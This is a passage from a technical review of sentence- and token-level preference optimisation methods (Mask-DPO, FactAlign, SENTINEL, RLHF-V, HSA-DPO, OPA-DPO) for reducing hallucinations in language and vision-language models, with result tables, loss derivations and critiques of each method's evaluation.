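The researchers also tested the trained model on 183 biographies, although its training data included none. They compared it with FactTune, trained on the same base model.

| Model | FActScore | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.29% | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| FactTune | 37.97% | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.39% | 12.2 | 15.2 |

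Mask-DPO halved the number of unsupported facts, but it also removed more than a quarter of the supported ones, while FactTune removed only 5%. FactTune scores slightly higher when recall also counts. With a target of $K = 16.8$ supported facts (the untrained model's average), the average counts in the table give an F1@K of 0.56 for FactTune, 0.55 for Mask-DPO and 0.52 for the untrained model. FactTune has an advantage here because it used FActScore to rank its training pairs. There is also no biography result for plain DPO with ANAH-v2's labels, so this test cannot show how well the benefit of masking carries over to new kinds of question.

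An example in the paper shows how an answer can become more accurate by becoming less informative. Asked what a hei-tiki is, the untrained model described a pendant of carved greenstone that Māori women traditionally wore, and the reference document confirms both details. The trained model left them out and wrote that the pendant's exact purpose "is not well-documented". It also added a line introducing "some key facts" and ended by saying it hoped the answer had helped.

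To check writing quality, Gu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model. Average perplexity fell from 44.2 to 34.9, meaning the text became easier to predict. They take this as a sign that quality did not suffer, but vague and formulaic text is also easy to predict.

### Which answers and questions to train on

The source of the answers affected the score more than the mask did. When Gu and colleagues sampled both answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, the trained Llama model scored 59.4% on ANAH-v2 instead of 77.5%. When they sampled from Llama but gave it the reference document while it wrote the chosen answers, the score fell to 39.4%, ten points below the untrained model. In that run, the trained model's answers averaged more than twelve sentences, compared with about five before training.

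Lin and colleagues had found the same problem in their pilot for FLAME. Masking cannot solve it, because checking whether a sentence is true doesn't show whether the model knows the fact or would have to guess it.

Sampling temperature also had a large effect. The final score was 65.3% at a temperature of 0.25 and 68.0% at 0.5, compared with 74% to 78% at temperatures between 0.75 and 1. Answers sampled at low temperatures are more alike, so the best and worst of 32 are probably closer in accuracy.

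Another experiment varied the training questions. The full set has 2,682 topics with three questions each.

| Share of the data | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each topic. Each additional third of the data still raised the score by four to six points, so more questions would probably have raised it further.

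With one question per topic, Mask-DPO scored 69.0%, about the same as plain DPO with three (68.4%). By this measure, masking helped about as much as tripling the number of questions. This supports the idea that sentence labels mainly provide a cleaner signal from the same data, although ANAH-v2 was the only grader.

### The knowledge-graph hypothesis

Since the training and test topics do not overlap, the model must have learned something that carries over to new topics. Gu and colleagues propose that every language model has its own internal graph of topics, in which related topics are close together. They suggest that the model hallucinates when it confuses neighbouring topics, and that training on one topic separates it from its neighbours, making the model more accurate about them too.

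They tested two predictions. If the hypothesis is right, training on topics close to the test topics should help more than training on distant ones. They represented each topic as a vector, split the training topics into a near half and a far half, and trained a model on each. They repeated this for two models and used several sources of vectors:

| Source of the topic vectors | Near minus far, training Llama | Near minus far, training InternLM2 |
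|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.49 | 0.65 |
| InternLM2 | 0.22 | 2.43 |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| None (random split) | 0.56 | 0.77 |

In both cases the difference was largest when the vectors came from the model being trained. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the result comes from one split per condition, and even random halves differed by more than half a point. Grouping the data by question instead of by topic shrank the difference for Llama to 0.23 points.

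The second prediction is that training changes what the model knows and not just which of its possible answers it prefers. To test this, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest:

| Answers sampled | Untrained | Mask-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

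In earlier work on mathematics, the scores of trained and untrained models converged as the number of samples grew, which suggested that training had only made existing good answers more likely. Gu and colleagues conclude that factuality training is different because the gap between their trained and untrained models does not close. The gap does narrow by ten points, although part of that is unavoidable as the trained model's score approaches 100%.

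The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a maths answer has to contain the right result, whereas an answer to a factual question can score 100% with only safe, general sentences. A model that had only learned to write more cautiously would also stay ahead at every sample size.

As further evidence, Mask-DPO reports distances inside the model between the topic and the people, places and things in the answers, using 200 of the training pairs. After training, those in the chosen answers were closer to the topic and those in the rejected answers were further away. Training on these pairs could have caused both changes even if the model has no internal graph.

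The experiments therefore support the claim that factuality training carries over best to topics that the model represents similarly to the training topics, but they do not show that hallucinations come from confusing neighbouring topics. A more direct test would check whether the false details are true of a neighbouring topic, as when a biography credits Curie with the chemist Martin Klaproth's discovery of uranium.

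### What happens to the masked sentences

Masking a sentence removes its term from the loss but leaves the sentence in the text. If the chosen biography had begun with "She died in Paris", Mask-DPO would still have raised the probability of the true sentences after it, given that false one. Early errors can also lead to later ones. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that removing invented objects from the second sentence of an image caption made them less common in later sentences.

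The influence may be weaker in ordinary factual writing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that an error made only the next statement more likely to be wrong, and only slightly. *PRISM* (2026) accounts for such links by giving each sentence a risk score and adding risk from the earlier sentences it relies on, but it uses this for supervised fine-tuning on single answers, not preference pairs.

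A second problem is that the loss has no term that holds the probabilities of masked sentences in place. They still change, because the model uses the same weights for every sentence. Lowering the probability of "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" could also lower that of the similar, true sentence about the 1903 prize. Even the true sentences kept in the chosen answer can lose probability, because Mask-DPO inherits likelihood displacement, a weakness of plain DPO that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also describes.

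Amatya and colleagues did not include Mask-DPO in their reproduction study, but an outside test on medical images suggests that the lack of restraint can matter. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained two models that answer questions about scans and write chest X-ray reports. Mask-DPO beat plain DPO on seven of eight question-answering scores. On reports, Mask-DPO raised one model's score from 72.2 to 75.1 but lowered the other's from 71.6 to 58.4, while plain DPO changed each score by about a point or less.

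Their own method also rewards only selected words, but it adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model at any token. Without that penalty, its report score fell from 80.7 to 58.4. They report the same score for Mask-DPO, to two decimal places, so the two results may come from a single run. They also describe Mask-DPO as rewarding the words on which two answers differ, whereas the original selects sentences by their verdicts. In pairs that differ by only a few words, masking by difference removes most of the text, so drift is probably a bigger danger there than in the original method.

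*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of some text in the loss instead of removing it, to train models not to go along with autistic children's mistakes in therapy dialogues. In each rejected reply, words that also occur in the chosen reply count less, and words that differ count more. For one of the three models, GPT-4.1 judged the replies good in 92.3% of 182 test dialogues, compared with 86.8% after plain DPO, a difference of ten replies.

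The mask can also leave much more text on one side of a pair than on the other. Suppose a weak model's best answer is 30% correct and its worst is entirely false. The mask might then keep 60 tokens of the chosen answer and all 200 of the rejected one. If the log-probability of every token fell by 0.05, the gap between the two masked sums would grow by 7 and the loss would fall, even though the model had not learned to tell true sentences from false ones. Plain DPO has this problem only when the answers differ in length. Dividing each masked sum by the number of tokens it includes would remove the effect, but Gu and colleagues do not test this.

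### Position and style

Sentences near the end of an answer are more often false, so the mask affects early and late sentences differently. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that accuracy fell from 51% for early facts to 30% for later ones. If both answers in a pair followed these rates, Mask-DPO would raise the probability of 51% of the early sentences in the chosen answer and lower the probability of 49% of those in the rejected one, so the two effects would nearly balance. For late sentences, it would raise 30% and lower 70%. The model could then learn to stop earlier instead of learning which late statements are false.

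Plain DPO can shorten answers too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that more accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and that DPO exploits this difference. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, answers averaged 5.3 sentences before training, 3.7 after plain DPO and 4.0 after Mask-DPO, so masking did not make the shortening worse on these questions.

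Masking should help preserve a model's style in one respect. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training in which the chosen answers were short and many of the long rejected ones were correct. The model already answered without giving reasons before DPO. Plain DPO shortened its average response further, from 28 words to 15, because penalising the long answers also penalised the reasons in them. Mask-DPO would exclude the correct sentences in those rejected answers from the penalty.

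But the mask favours sentences without facts. ANAH-v2 counts "I hope this helps" as correct, so Mask-DPO raises its probability when it appears in chosen answers and never lowers it when it appears in rejected ones. Under plain DPO, the increases and decreases roughly cancel for a stock phrase that is equally common on both sides. Filler does not seem to have become dominant in the experiment, since the number of facts per sentence rose from about five to six. Masking these sentences on both sides would remove the incentive and require no extra labelling, because ANAH-v2 already gives them a separate label.

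## Labelling sentences without pairs: FactAlign

FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels individual sentences as good or bad and needs no paired answers, so it can reward a true sentence in a poor answer. Mask-DPO needs two answers to each question and learns nothing from the true sentences in the worse one. In the main experiment, FactAlign doubled the number of claims in a small model's answers with almost no change in precision. The sentence labels seem to have helped mainly by keeping precision from falling as the answers grew.

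### Why KTO suits sentences

DPO can only compare texts that follow the same prompt. For a sentence, the prompt includes all the sentences before it, so the third sentences of the two Curie biographies don't form a valid pair. To get a valid pair, a developer has to take one unfinished answer and sample possible next sentences until there is both a true one and a false one.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, faced this difficulty when they tested Step-DPO, which pairs single steps of mathematical solutions. They needed a 70-billion-parameter model to find the wrong steps and sample replacements, and they dropped questions that remained unsolved after eight attempts.

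KTO needs only a good or bad label for each sentence, which the verifier has already produced. Huang and Chen chose KTO for this reason and called their sentence-level version fKTO.

### The sentence-level loss

fKTO treats sentence $s_i$ as a completion of the prompt plus the preceding sentences. With $r_i$ as the sentence's log-ratio,

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\lambda_i - v_i)\right],$$

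$$v_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta_f\,(r_i - z_0)\big) & \text{if } s_i \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta_f\,(z_0 - r_i)\big) & \text{if } s_i \text{ is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is whichever of $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ applies. A sentence is desirable only if the verifier supports all of its claims, so the threshold is 1.0. (The printed rule asks for a share of supported claims above 1.0, which is impossible, so the code presumably accepts exactly 1.0. The rule also leaves sentences without claims undefined.)

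FactAlign adds this term to the ordinary KTO loss on whole answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + 2.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}.$$

In the first term, an answer about facts is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. The strength is $\beta = 0.1$ for answers and $\beta_f = 0.5$ for sentences.

Suppose the better Curie biography counts as desirable and the worse one as undesirable. (With a target of 100 claims, both would really be far too short.) Before training, every log-ratio and the reference point are 0. If $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, the loss multiplies the gradient of each sentence's log-probability by these amounts:

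| Sentence | Answer term | Sentence term | Total | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the better biography | +0.025 | +0.0625 | +0.0875 | raises it |
| False, in the better biography ("She died in Paris") | +0.025 | −0.0625 | −0.0375 | ignores it |
| False, in the worse biography | −0.025 | −0.0625 | −0.0875 | lowers it |
| True, in the worse biography (the 1903 prize) | −0.025 | +0.0625 | +0.0375 | ignores it |

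FactAlign pushes all eight sentences in the right direction. But the sentence term divides by the number of sentences, $N$, so its push on each sentence is $0.25/N$, while the answer term's push is 0.025 per sentence regardless of length. The two are equal at ten sentences. In longer answers, the answer term is larger at first, so a false sentence in a desirable answer still becomes more likely.

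During training, the sentence term becomes stronger relative to the answer term. The answer's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios, so its logistic function flattens sooner. If every sentence in a desirable 15-sentence answer reaches a log-ratio of 2 while the reference point stays at 0, the answer term's push drops to about 0.005, while the sentence term's is 0.013.

### Why the sentence term gets a larger strength

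Huang and Chen suggest that a single sentence has a smaller log-ratio than a whole answer, so it needs a larger $\beta_f$ to have a comparable effect. With $\beta_f = 0.1$, a true sentence reaches 90% of its maximum value only when its log-ratio exceeds the reference point by 22. If the reference point doesn't change, the sentence must become more than three billion times as likely. With $\beta_f = 0.5$, a factor of 81 is enough. A whole answer can reach 22 through small gains on hundreds of tokens.

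The exact strength matters less than this suggests. After one round of training, F1@100 was 77.1 with a strength of 0.5, 75.9 with 0.1 and 75.1 with 1.0. These are single runs, and differences this small could be noise. Step-KTO, which used a strength of 0.1 throughout, also improved on plain KTO.

The flattening might also give some protection against wrong labels, though not at the start of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO's gradient shrinks towards zero for texts whose log-ratio is very far from the reference point, and they argue that many of these texts are mislabelled. But every sentence starts with a log-ratio of 0, where the gradient is largest, so when the verifier wrongly rejects a true sentence, training at first pushes its probability down at full strength.

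The balance of labels could be a bigger problem. For whole answers, the threshold of 0.75 gave roughly equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, and moving it to 0.65 or 0.85 lowered F1@100 by about three points. Sentence labels are probably less balanced. If 77% of claims are supported, errors are independent and a sentence has 4.4 claims, only about a third of sentences would be labelled desirable. By Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule of thumb, desirable sentences should then count two to three times as much as undesirable ones. Huang and Chen don't report the balance of their sentence labels or a correction for it.

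### Results in 2024

The main experiment used gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 new questions on each of 38 topics, the model answered them, and the verifier labelled the answers. Training also used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose pairs Huang and Chen split into separate good and bad answers. The test set, LongFact, has different questions on the same topics and asks for as many details and examples as possible.

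| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 61.74 | 77.41% | 66.8 | 15 |
| gemma-2b with FactAlign | 86.51 | 79.59% | 135.1 | 28 |
| Phi-3-mini | 66.91 | 74.41% | 81.5 | 21 |
| Phi-3-mini with FactAlign | 82.31 | 78.29% | 106.7 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.98 | 71.89% | 121.5 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B with FactAlign | 87.32 | 78.46% | 132.6 | 29 |

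(The last column follows from the two before it.)

After training, gemma-2b made almost twice as many unsupported claims per answer as before. Its F1@100 still rose by 25 points because the number of supported claims also doubled, from about 52 to 108, and passed the target of 100. If precision had stayed at 77.41% and only the length had changed, the average counts would give an F1@100 of about 87. Almost all of the gain on this model therefore comes from volume. (The reported scores fit only if recall counts supported claims. The paper's printed formula, which counts all claims, would give the untrained gemma-2b about 72.)

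The Llama-3-8B results are better evidence that FactAlign improves accuracy. The model already wrote long answers, and training added only 9% more claims while reducing the number of unsupported claims by about a sixth. By the same calculation, length explains about a third of its gain. Its FActScore on biographies also rose from 55.0% to 62.8%, while gemma-2b's rose from 57.0% to 59.8%.

The pressure to write more comes from the labels on whole answers. To score above 0.75 on F1@100, even an error-free answer needs more than 60 claims, and one with gemma-2b's original precision needs about 94. The answer-level term therefore lowers the probability of every sentence in a short, accurate answer. The sentence labels set no target for the number of claims, although they may favour length indirectly. Li and colleagues warn that a fixed reward for every faithful statement can encourage factual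 padding.

Huang and Chen show that developers can change this pressure. They trained models on answers labelled by precision, answers labelled by recall, and mixtures of the two. Precision labels alone gave the highest precision, recall labels alone gave the highest recall, and mixtures fell in between.

FactAlign also made gemma-2b more helpful, raising its MT-Bench score from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10. The other two models, which had already been through preference training, gained less than 0.1. This suggests that gemma-2b's improvement came from the general preference data, not the factuality labels.

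### What the sentence term adds

The most useful comparison removes one part of the method at a time and trains gemma-2b for a single round:

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.74 | 77.41% |
| FactAlign, one round | 77.10 | 78.44% |
| Without the sentence term | 73.12 | 73.27% |
| Without factuality data | 68.86 | 69.93% |
| Without general preference data | 61.33 | 65.72% |

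Removing the sentence term lowered F1@100 by 4.0 points and precision by 5.2 points. Together, the two scores imply that the models wrote about 97 claims per answer with the sentence term and 100 without it. The sentence term therefore had little effect on length, but it cut unsupported claims from about 27 to 21 per answer and added about three supported ones.

Both models wrote far more than the untrained one, which made about 67 claims. Precision fell by four points in the model trained without sentence labels and rose by one point in the model trained with them. Training on general preferences alone lowered precision by more than seven points but raised F1@100 by seven, because F1@100 can rise when a model's responses become longer but less accurate.

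This comparison isolates the sentence term better than the headline result does, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Removing the term also removes much of the total gradient, and there is no run with randomly assigned sentence labels or a stronger answer term. Labelling whole answers by precision might also have prevented some of the drop. No version without the sentence term was trained for three rounds, so the term's contribution to the final 86.51 is unknown. The test used the same kind of verifier as the training labels, which may exaggerate the benefit.

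The benefits only partly carried over to new topics. When Huang and Chen trained on half of the topics, the model scored 76.5 on those and 72.2 on the other half. Training on general preference data alone gave 69.5 and 68.2, so the factuality data added seven points on the training topics and four on the others.

### Instability, general data and resampling

The sentence loss occasionally made training unstable. Huang and Chen suspect that its estimate was noisy because answers with sentence labels were too rare among the general preference data. The Hugging Face page for their released Llama model, *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, lists a general dataset called kto-mix-14k. If that dataset has 14,000 examples and each of the 1,140 factual questions supplied one answer, a batch of 16 would contain about one answer with sentence labels.

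The reference point $z_0$ may add to the noise. Sampling new answers at every training step would be slow, so KTO estimates $z_0$ by pairing prompts in a small batch with answers to other prompts. If a batch contained few sentence-labelled answers, such an estimate would be unreliable for sentences. Step-KTO defines a separate reference point for reasoning steps, whereas the fKTO formula reuses the one for answers.

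Without the general data, gemma-2b overfitted and often repeated itself, and its precision fell almost 12 points below the untrained model's. Results also got worse when Amatya and colleagues retrained gemma-2b without this data. The labels do little to prevent repetition, because a true sentence is still true when repeated.

FactAlign also depends on fresh answers. Training several times on the same answers made the model worse, while three rounds with new questions and answers raised F1@100 from 77.1 to 86.5. Fresh answers matter especially for sentence labels, because each labelled sentence follows text that the updated model may no longer write. But precision rose by only 1.2 points over the last two rounds, so most of this gain again came from making more claims. The extra rounds also added new questions, and no run used the same number of questions with answers from the original model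 only.

### Later methods without pairs

Later researchers have applied sentence-level KTO more directly to mathematics than to factual writing. Step-KTO, on which Chen also worked, adds a loss on individual steps to a loss on the final answer. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a reference solution and had it judge each step. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.2% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 60.6% after plain KTO. It solved 19 of 40 competition problems, compared with 14 for plain KTO, and the two methods tied on a harder set of 30. The gain from step labels was modest, even though a maths answer can't score higher just by being longer.

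*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies KTO to factual questions that a model answers after writing out its reasoning. The label still covers the whole text, but segments of the reasoning get different weights. Language models sort the segments into 15 kinds, such as retrieval, comparison and self-verification. A segment in a good example gets more weight if the transition from the previous segment's kind to its own is more typical of successful reasoning than of all examples together. For bad examples, the comparison uses failed reasoning instead of successful reasoning.

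With Qwen3-8B, these weights raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 35.5% with plain KTO to 37.3%, and F1@K on LongFact from 80.7 to 83.3. Supervised fine-tuning did better on LongFact, at 85.0. The method avoids the extra work and mistakes of a verifier, but it does not distinguish true segments from false ones. Like plain KTO, it still lowers the probability of a correct statement in a failed piece of reasoning.

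*PRISM* keeps the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every word in the target answer, and adds a penalty for high confidence in factual words from risky sentences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(-\log(1 - p_t)\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target word, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in factual passages, and $\alpha_t$ grows with the risk. The penalty applies only when the target word is the model's first choice and would still be after the intended reduction. PRISM can therefore make a model less certain of a doubtful date, but the penalty is not meant to replace the date with another. This is much gentler than FactAlign's correction, and it suits training answers whose errors have no known fix.

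Methods for making good passages more likely and bad ones less likely without pairs existed before FactAlign. *EFUF* (2024) did this for image descriptions by reversing the usual training loss on phrases that mention objects not in the picture. Reversing the loss alone can leave a model unable to write coherent sentences, so EFUF also trains on phrases about objects that are in the picture and on complete sentences. KTO partly guards against this problem because it lowers a bad sentence's probability less strongly once the sentence has become unlikely enough.

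*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) reuses EFUF's automatic labels, which are based on a score for how well a phrase matches the image. One threshold selects the good phrases and another selects the hallucinated ones, so doubtful cases can be left out. FactAlign could likewise leave out sentences that are only partly supported. Another option is to use units smaller than a sentence. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) gives every token its own KTO value and reference point, though for generating speech rather than checking facts.

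## Building pairs that differ in one sentence or claim

FactAlign uses KTO because a sentence seldom comes with a natural alternative for comparison. Other methods create the alternative by building pairs of texts that are the same except for one sentence, phrase or fact, so that ordinary DPO has little else to learn from. Most of the experiments use models that describe images. The pairs work well there, though checking the text carefully seems to matter more than giving the changed words extra weight.

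### One sentence of the Curie biography

Suppose both texts in a pair begin "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She and her husband Pierre discovered radium." The chosen text continues "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", and the rejected text has "1921" instead. Let $c$ stand for everything before the year. It has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels, and DPO's gap becomes

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{1911} \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{1911} \mid x, c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{1921} \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{1921} \mid x, c)}.$$

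A language model gives every possible next token a score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing $e^z$ by the sum over all tokens. If each year is a single token, that sum is the same for both years and cancels too:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{1911} \mid x, c) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{1921} \mid x, c) = z_{1911} - z_{1921}.$$

The loss therefore acts directly on two scores. If "1921" starts out three times as likely as "1911", raising the score of "1911" by 1 and lowering the score of "1921" by 1 makes "1911" about 2.5 times as likely as "1921". The probabilities of other words can still change, because training adjusts shared weights rather than the scores themselves. Likelihood displacement also remains possible, since the two texts are almost identical.

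The cancellation is exact only for the words before the change. If both texts went on to say "She died in the French Alps", those words would follow different years, so their probabilities would differ slightly and add some noise to the gap. Ending both texts with the changed sentence avoids this.

### Alternative next sentences

Peng and colleagues build pairs that end this way for image descriptions, with a method called SENTINEL:

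1. The model samples several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A parser lists the objects in each candidate, and two object detectors look for them in the image.
3. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as invented if neither does. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.
4. A candidate with only real objects becomes the chosen sentence, and one with an invented object becomes the rejected sentence.
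5. The chosen sentence joins the description, and the process repeats from there.

The loss is ordinary DPO, with the description so far as part of the prompt. About 4,000 images gave 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open image-language model. The researchers then varied the training data and tested each version on Object HalBench, a set of 300 image descriptions:

| Training pairs | Descriptions with an invented object | Object mentions that are invented |
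|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 27.9% |
| Whole descriptions | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Next sentences, after verified text | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Next sentences, after the model's usual text | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Next sentences, after text with invented objects | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Next sentences, at the first error only | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Next sentences, reworded by GPT-4 | 4.8% | 2.9% |

Training on whole descriptions achieved 88% of SENTINEL's reduction with the same number of pairs. But these pairs were unusually clean, because the researchers built the chosen descriptions from verified sentences and the rejected ones from sentences with invented objects. Training would therefore have pushed few sentences in the wrong direction, so SENTINEL's advantage here probably comes from the shared context rather than from fixing wrong labels. The advantage might be larger over ordinary sampled descriptions, which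 mix real and invented objects.

The text before the paired sentences has to be accurate as well as shared. Training on pairs that followed the model's usual text worked only slightly better than training on whole descriptions, and training on pairs that followed text with invented objects worked worse.

Training only at the first error made results one percentage point worse. The loss is small, perhaps because errors in image descriptions tend to lead to more errors, so preventing the first also prevents some of the later ones. Errors in factual writing seem less closely linked, so training only at the first error would leave most of a biography's later errors in place. Even the full method always continues from correct text, so the model gets no practice at recovering after a mistake.

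The quality of the verifier mattered more than most of these choices. In a separate comparison, 6.6% of descriptions contained an invented object when SENTINEL used both detectors, compared with 14.3% or 12.3% when it used only one, depending on the detector. Treating disputed objects as real raised the rate from 4.3% to 10.3%, while treating them as invented raised it to 8.3%. Accepting doubtful statements therefore did more harm than rejecting them, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse when they corrupted BALTO's labels. Peng and colleagues suggest that accepting them did more harm because a wrongly accepted object also enters the context for later pairs.

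Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) retested the released model in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* and found that some of its scores had dropped after training. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with annotated objects, its descriptions mentioned 43.7% of the objects, down from 50.5%. Its accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other fell from 58.5% to 48.7%. Object detectors check only whether objects are present, so the training pairs were not designed to teach relations.

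The drop in coverage may come from candidates that differ in specificity as well as truth. After "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the true candidate might be "She became a famous scientist" and the false one "She discovered uranium". DPO would then favour vagueness as much as truth. SENTINEL also requires the chosen sentence to mention something already in the description, which could discourage the model from introducing new objects.

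### Correcting an answer

A minimal correction keeps the subject the same and changes only the error. For *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators corrected the false parts of 1,400 answers about images. Each corrected answer became the chosen one, and the original became the rejected one. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Corrections take more work than a ranking, but they show both where an error is and what should replace it. According to the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier method called FDPO has only labels for accurate, inaccurate and analytical segments.

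Yu and colleagues also changed the loss. Their "dense" DPO replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right],$$

where $y_u$ is the unchanged text, $y_c$ is the corrected text and $\gamma = 5$. Treating words as tokens, "1921" would have 38% of the weight in the nine-word Curie sentence instead of 11%. But the eight words before it cancel anyway, so in this case the extra weight only makes the same push about 3.5 times as strong. It changes the balance between words only when unchanged text follows a correction.

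The training reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 74.7% to 55.5%, according to human annotators. Fine-tuning on an existing set of visual questions accounted for about half of this, lowering the share to 65.1%. Adding the corrections with plain DPO lowered it to 57.5%, and the weights contributed the last two points, a difference of three answers out of the 146 in the test.

Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrections worked about as well as ten times as many human rankings of whole answers. But another project had collected those rankings to train LLaVA, while this experiment trained a model called Muffin. If Muffin would rarely have written the ranked answers, part of the advantage comes from which model wrote the answers rather than from the finer labels.

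### Weighting errors by severity

Some later methods weight serious errors more heavily than small ones. In HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), a detection model finds the errors, another model rewrites them, and the loss multiplies the log-probability of the rejected answer by a severity weight. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPA-DPO, which uses GPT-4V to score the severity of each false sentence and weights the tokens in it accordingly.

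*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) compared HSA-DPO with plain DPO on the same 8,386 pairs. The table shows this result alongside three other comparisons with and without weights. All figures are the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

| Method and model | Test | Untrained | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, Muffin | 146 answers judged by people | 74.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
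| HSA-DPO, LLaVA 13B (Peng and colleagues) | Object HalBench | 46.0% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| | AMBER | 31.9% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| HSA-DPO, LLaVA 7B (Alqahtani and colleagues) | Object HalBench | 53.0% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| | AMBER | 35.9% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| OPA-DPO, LLaVA 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Object HalBench | 55.7% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| | AMBER | 34.7% | 12.6% | 11.6% |

The weights help a little in most of the comparisons and never account for much of the improvement. HSA-DPO may also work poorly on pairs that share most of their text, because it weights the rejected answer but not the chosen one, so the loss terms for identical words no longer cancel. With a weight of 2, the loss would lower the probability of the shared text, most of which is true.

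Alqahtani and colleagues also tried severity as a margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda \bar{S})\big)\big],$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average severity of the errors in the rejected answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The idea is that a worse answer needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. But with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, even the highest severity makes the first push only 2.5% stronger, so it would be surprising if this changed the results. The margin models scored 36.0% and 40.3% on Object HalBench, on either side of plain DPO's 37.7%. They also differed in their training pairs, and each result comes from one run.

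The training pairs differed because two language models had first reviewed the corrections. They could reject a pair if, for example, the "corrected" answer still contained the error or had lost useful information. Both reviewers rejected 7% of the pairs, or 15% after seeing two worked examples. A smaller model then tried to repair the rejected pairs. The stricter review led to more repairs, but the margin model trained on the resulting pairs was the worse of the two.

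### Corrections that the model would not write

A person or a stronger model may write a correction that the policy would almost never produce. Yang and colleagues call such text off-policy and argue that DPO can hardly learn from it. Suppose training raises the probability of a corrected sentence from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-10}$. Its log-ratio is then 46. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected sentence's probability has not changed, the weight on DPO's gradient has already fallen to 2% of its initial value, yet the model would write the correction only once in ten billion attempts.

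Their measurements fit this account, since plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability per token on 200 heavily revised answers. To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, then use the fine-tuned copy as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Before this training, 34.7% of the 7B model's answers on AMBER contained a hallucination. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 23.2%, DPO alone to 22.6%, and both together to 11.6%.

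OPA-DPO also adds a term that penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred answers, to counter likelihood displacement. The term reduced the share of answers that ended in endless repetition from 6.7% to 0.6%. The full method still lowered object coverage from 51.6% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning alone had raised coverage slightly, so the loss came from the DPO stage.

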